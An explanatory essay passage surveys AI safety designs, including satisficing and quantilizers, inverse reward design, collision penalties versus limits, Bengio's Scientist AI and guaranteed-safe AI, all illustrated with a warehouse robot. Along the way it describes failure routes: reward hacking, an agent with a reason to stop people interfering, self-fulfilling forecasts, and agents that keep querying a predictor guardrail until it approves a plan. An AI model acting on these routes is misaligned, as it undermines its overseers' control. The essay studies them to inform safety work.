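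Many plans fulfill the same aspiration, so the agent can choose a safe one. One proposed criterion measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. The warehouse robot would avoid parking beside an unstable stack of pallets, even if it had no intention of touching them. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy. Because these criteria are also imperfect proxies, the researchers advise against fully optimizing them and suggest using them to make risky actions less likely. An aspiration can also limit probabilities directly, for example by requiring at least a 90% chance of finishing the deliveries and at most a 1% chance of a collision.

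An older worry about satisficers, agents that settle for "enough", is that they may create agents that don't. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one whose goal is an expected nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Turning itself into a maximizer, or building one, would also meet the goal, often more reliably, and a rule that accepts any sufficient plan would allow this. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would seldom do it if its base distribution gives building a maximizer a very low probability.

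Putting an upper limit on the aspiration partly solves the problem, because a helper that makes as many paperclips as it can will overshoot the limit. But the agent could still build a helper that maximizes the chance of hitting the target exactly. One reader of the project's online posts objected that even a limited goal can lead to conflict, because an agent aiming for only a few trillion paperclips still has a reason to stop people from interfering. One of the researchers agreed that modest goals aren't enough for safety and said that such a system should refuse a task that conflicts so badly with what other people want, which again requires someone or something to recognize the conflict.

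### Reading the formula as a clue

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who also wrote about the off-switch game, suggest in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that an agent should treat its written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted. Designers usually write a formula with a particular setting in mind, and check that it works there. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts the assumption, they are likely to choose a proxy that leads to good behavior in the training environment. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ the true one and $M$ that environment, Bayes' rule gives

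$$P(r^*\mid \tilde r,M)\ \propto\ P(\tilde r\mid r^*,M)\,P(r^*).$$

Suppose the owners tested their formula in a dry warehouse, and the robot later finds a wet floor on its route. The formula deducts no points for wet floors, but the owners would have written the same formula whether or not they minded the robot crossing them. So the robot learns nothing from the omission and keeps its original estimate, perhaps a 5% chance that crossing loses 10 points. It can deliver three parcels if it crosses and two if it goes around, and each parcel earns one point. A robot that maximized its expected score would cross, because $3-0.05\times10=2.5$, which is more than 2. The 2017 proposal has the robot avoid states where its estimates vary widely, so it goes around. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in experiments, and describes a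 version that asks the user about uncertain situations.

This caution also makes the robot avoid new things that are harmless. It would avoid a freshly painted floor for the same reason as a wet one, unless it can ask. The calculation also takes a lot of computation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that estimating how likely a designer was to write one formula requires comparing it with every other formula they could have written, which is intractable unless there are only a few.

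A worse failure occurs when the designers miss something during testing. If the simulated warehouse contained people, and the robot nudged them aside without anyone noticing, the method treats the owners' satisfaction with the formula as evidence that nudging is fine. The method protects against situations the owners never considered, but it can make the robot more confident that behavior they overlooked in testing is acceptable.

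### A price or a limit

Guardrails instead weaken optimization by penalizing some plans or ruling them out. Suppose the robot has two plans for a crowded loading dock. The owners can either subtract five points per collision or forbid any plan with more than 0.05 expected collisions.

| Plan | Parcels | Expected collisions | Score with penalty | Allowed under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through the crowd | 9 | 1 | 4 | No |
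| Wait for the crowd to leave | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

The robot pushes through the crowd under the penalty but waits under the limit. An owner who knows that no shift can bring in more than 40 parcels could set the penalty at 50, and the robot would never accept a certain collision. It would still accept a 4% chance of one for three extra parcels, because that risk lowers its expected score by only two points.

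If every available plan exceeds the limit, the robot needs a fallback, and even stopping can be dangerous in the path of a forklift. A planner can also choose plans right at the limit every time. If it makes 100 decisions in a shift, each with 0.05 expected collisions, the shift averages five. The owners could instead set one limit for the whole shift, much as a quantilizer can rank whole sequences. Laidlaw and colleagues add that constraints only shift the difficulty from specifying the reward correctly to specifying the constraints correctly.

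Both guardrails apply only to predicted collisions, so even a small error rate in the world model can defeat them. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 fast but dangerous plans, and its world model recognizes 99% of them as dangerous. About ten get past the limit, and the robot chooses one of them because they are faster than any safe plan. Yu (2026) similarly warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe, since errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

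### Separating prediction from choice

Bengio's Scientist AI, the proposal behind his dispute with LeCun, would go further by building a system that doesn't choose actions. Bengio and colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. People could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another agent's proposed action would cause harm.

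Even a predictor can acquire something like a goal if training rewards it for being right and its answers influence events. If the warehouse displays its forecast of which aisle will be crowded, workers may avoid that aisle and make the forecast wrong. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts instead. The proposal guards against this by fixing the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, and by asking only hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

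A separate predictor makes a better guardrail than one trained along with the agent, because it isn't rewarded for approving plans. But an agent that keeps proposing plans until the predictor approves one can still exploit the predictor's mistakes. And a short program that queries the predictor for the action that would deliver the most parcels, and then takes that action, is a planner with an unusually good world model. The separation therefore protects people only as long as they control which programs can query the predictor and act on its answers. In the proposal, non-agentic systems are expected to bring enough benefit to make this restraint worthwhile, but a company whose rivals sell agents may not agree.

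Bengio also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which allows a system to act but requires a quantitative safety guarantee first. A world model describes how the system could affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee might be a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation. An objective slot fits this approach well because the owners can change the robot's task while the safety specification stays the same.

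The model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, but it has to cover all of them, and it should be conservative where possible. For example, people usually walk at about 1.4 meters per second, but the model could allow for movement in any direction at up to 3. If the robot needs half a second to stop, it then has to keep 1.5 meters from everyone in addition to its own braking distance, instead of the 0.7 meters that would be enough for a typical walker. This extends the proof to a worker who stumbles or suddenly turns around. But it also makes the robot wait in narrow aisles that workers share safely every day, and the proof still doesn't cover someone who rides a bicycle through the warehouse at 5 meters per second.

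Engineers can write such a model by hand for distances and speeds, but not for "don't manipulate anyone", which would need a model of people and a precise definition of manipulation. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents make their learned world models formally checkable by building a simpler symbolic version alongside the predictive one. It cites early work in which researchers could measure how far the symbolic version departs from the predictive one, but presents the combination as a vision for future systems. Even if it succeeds, engineers will still have to find out how well the predictive model matches the real warehouse. Yu lists the measurements needed to connect a model's behavior in tests to safety in operation as future work.
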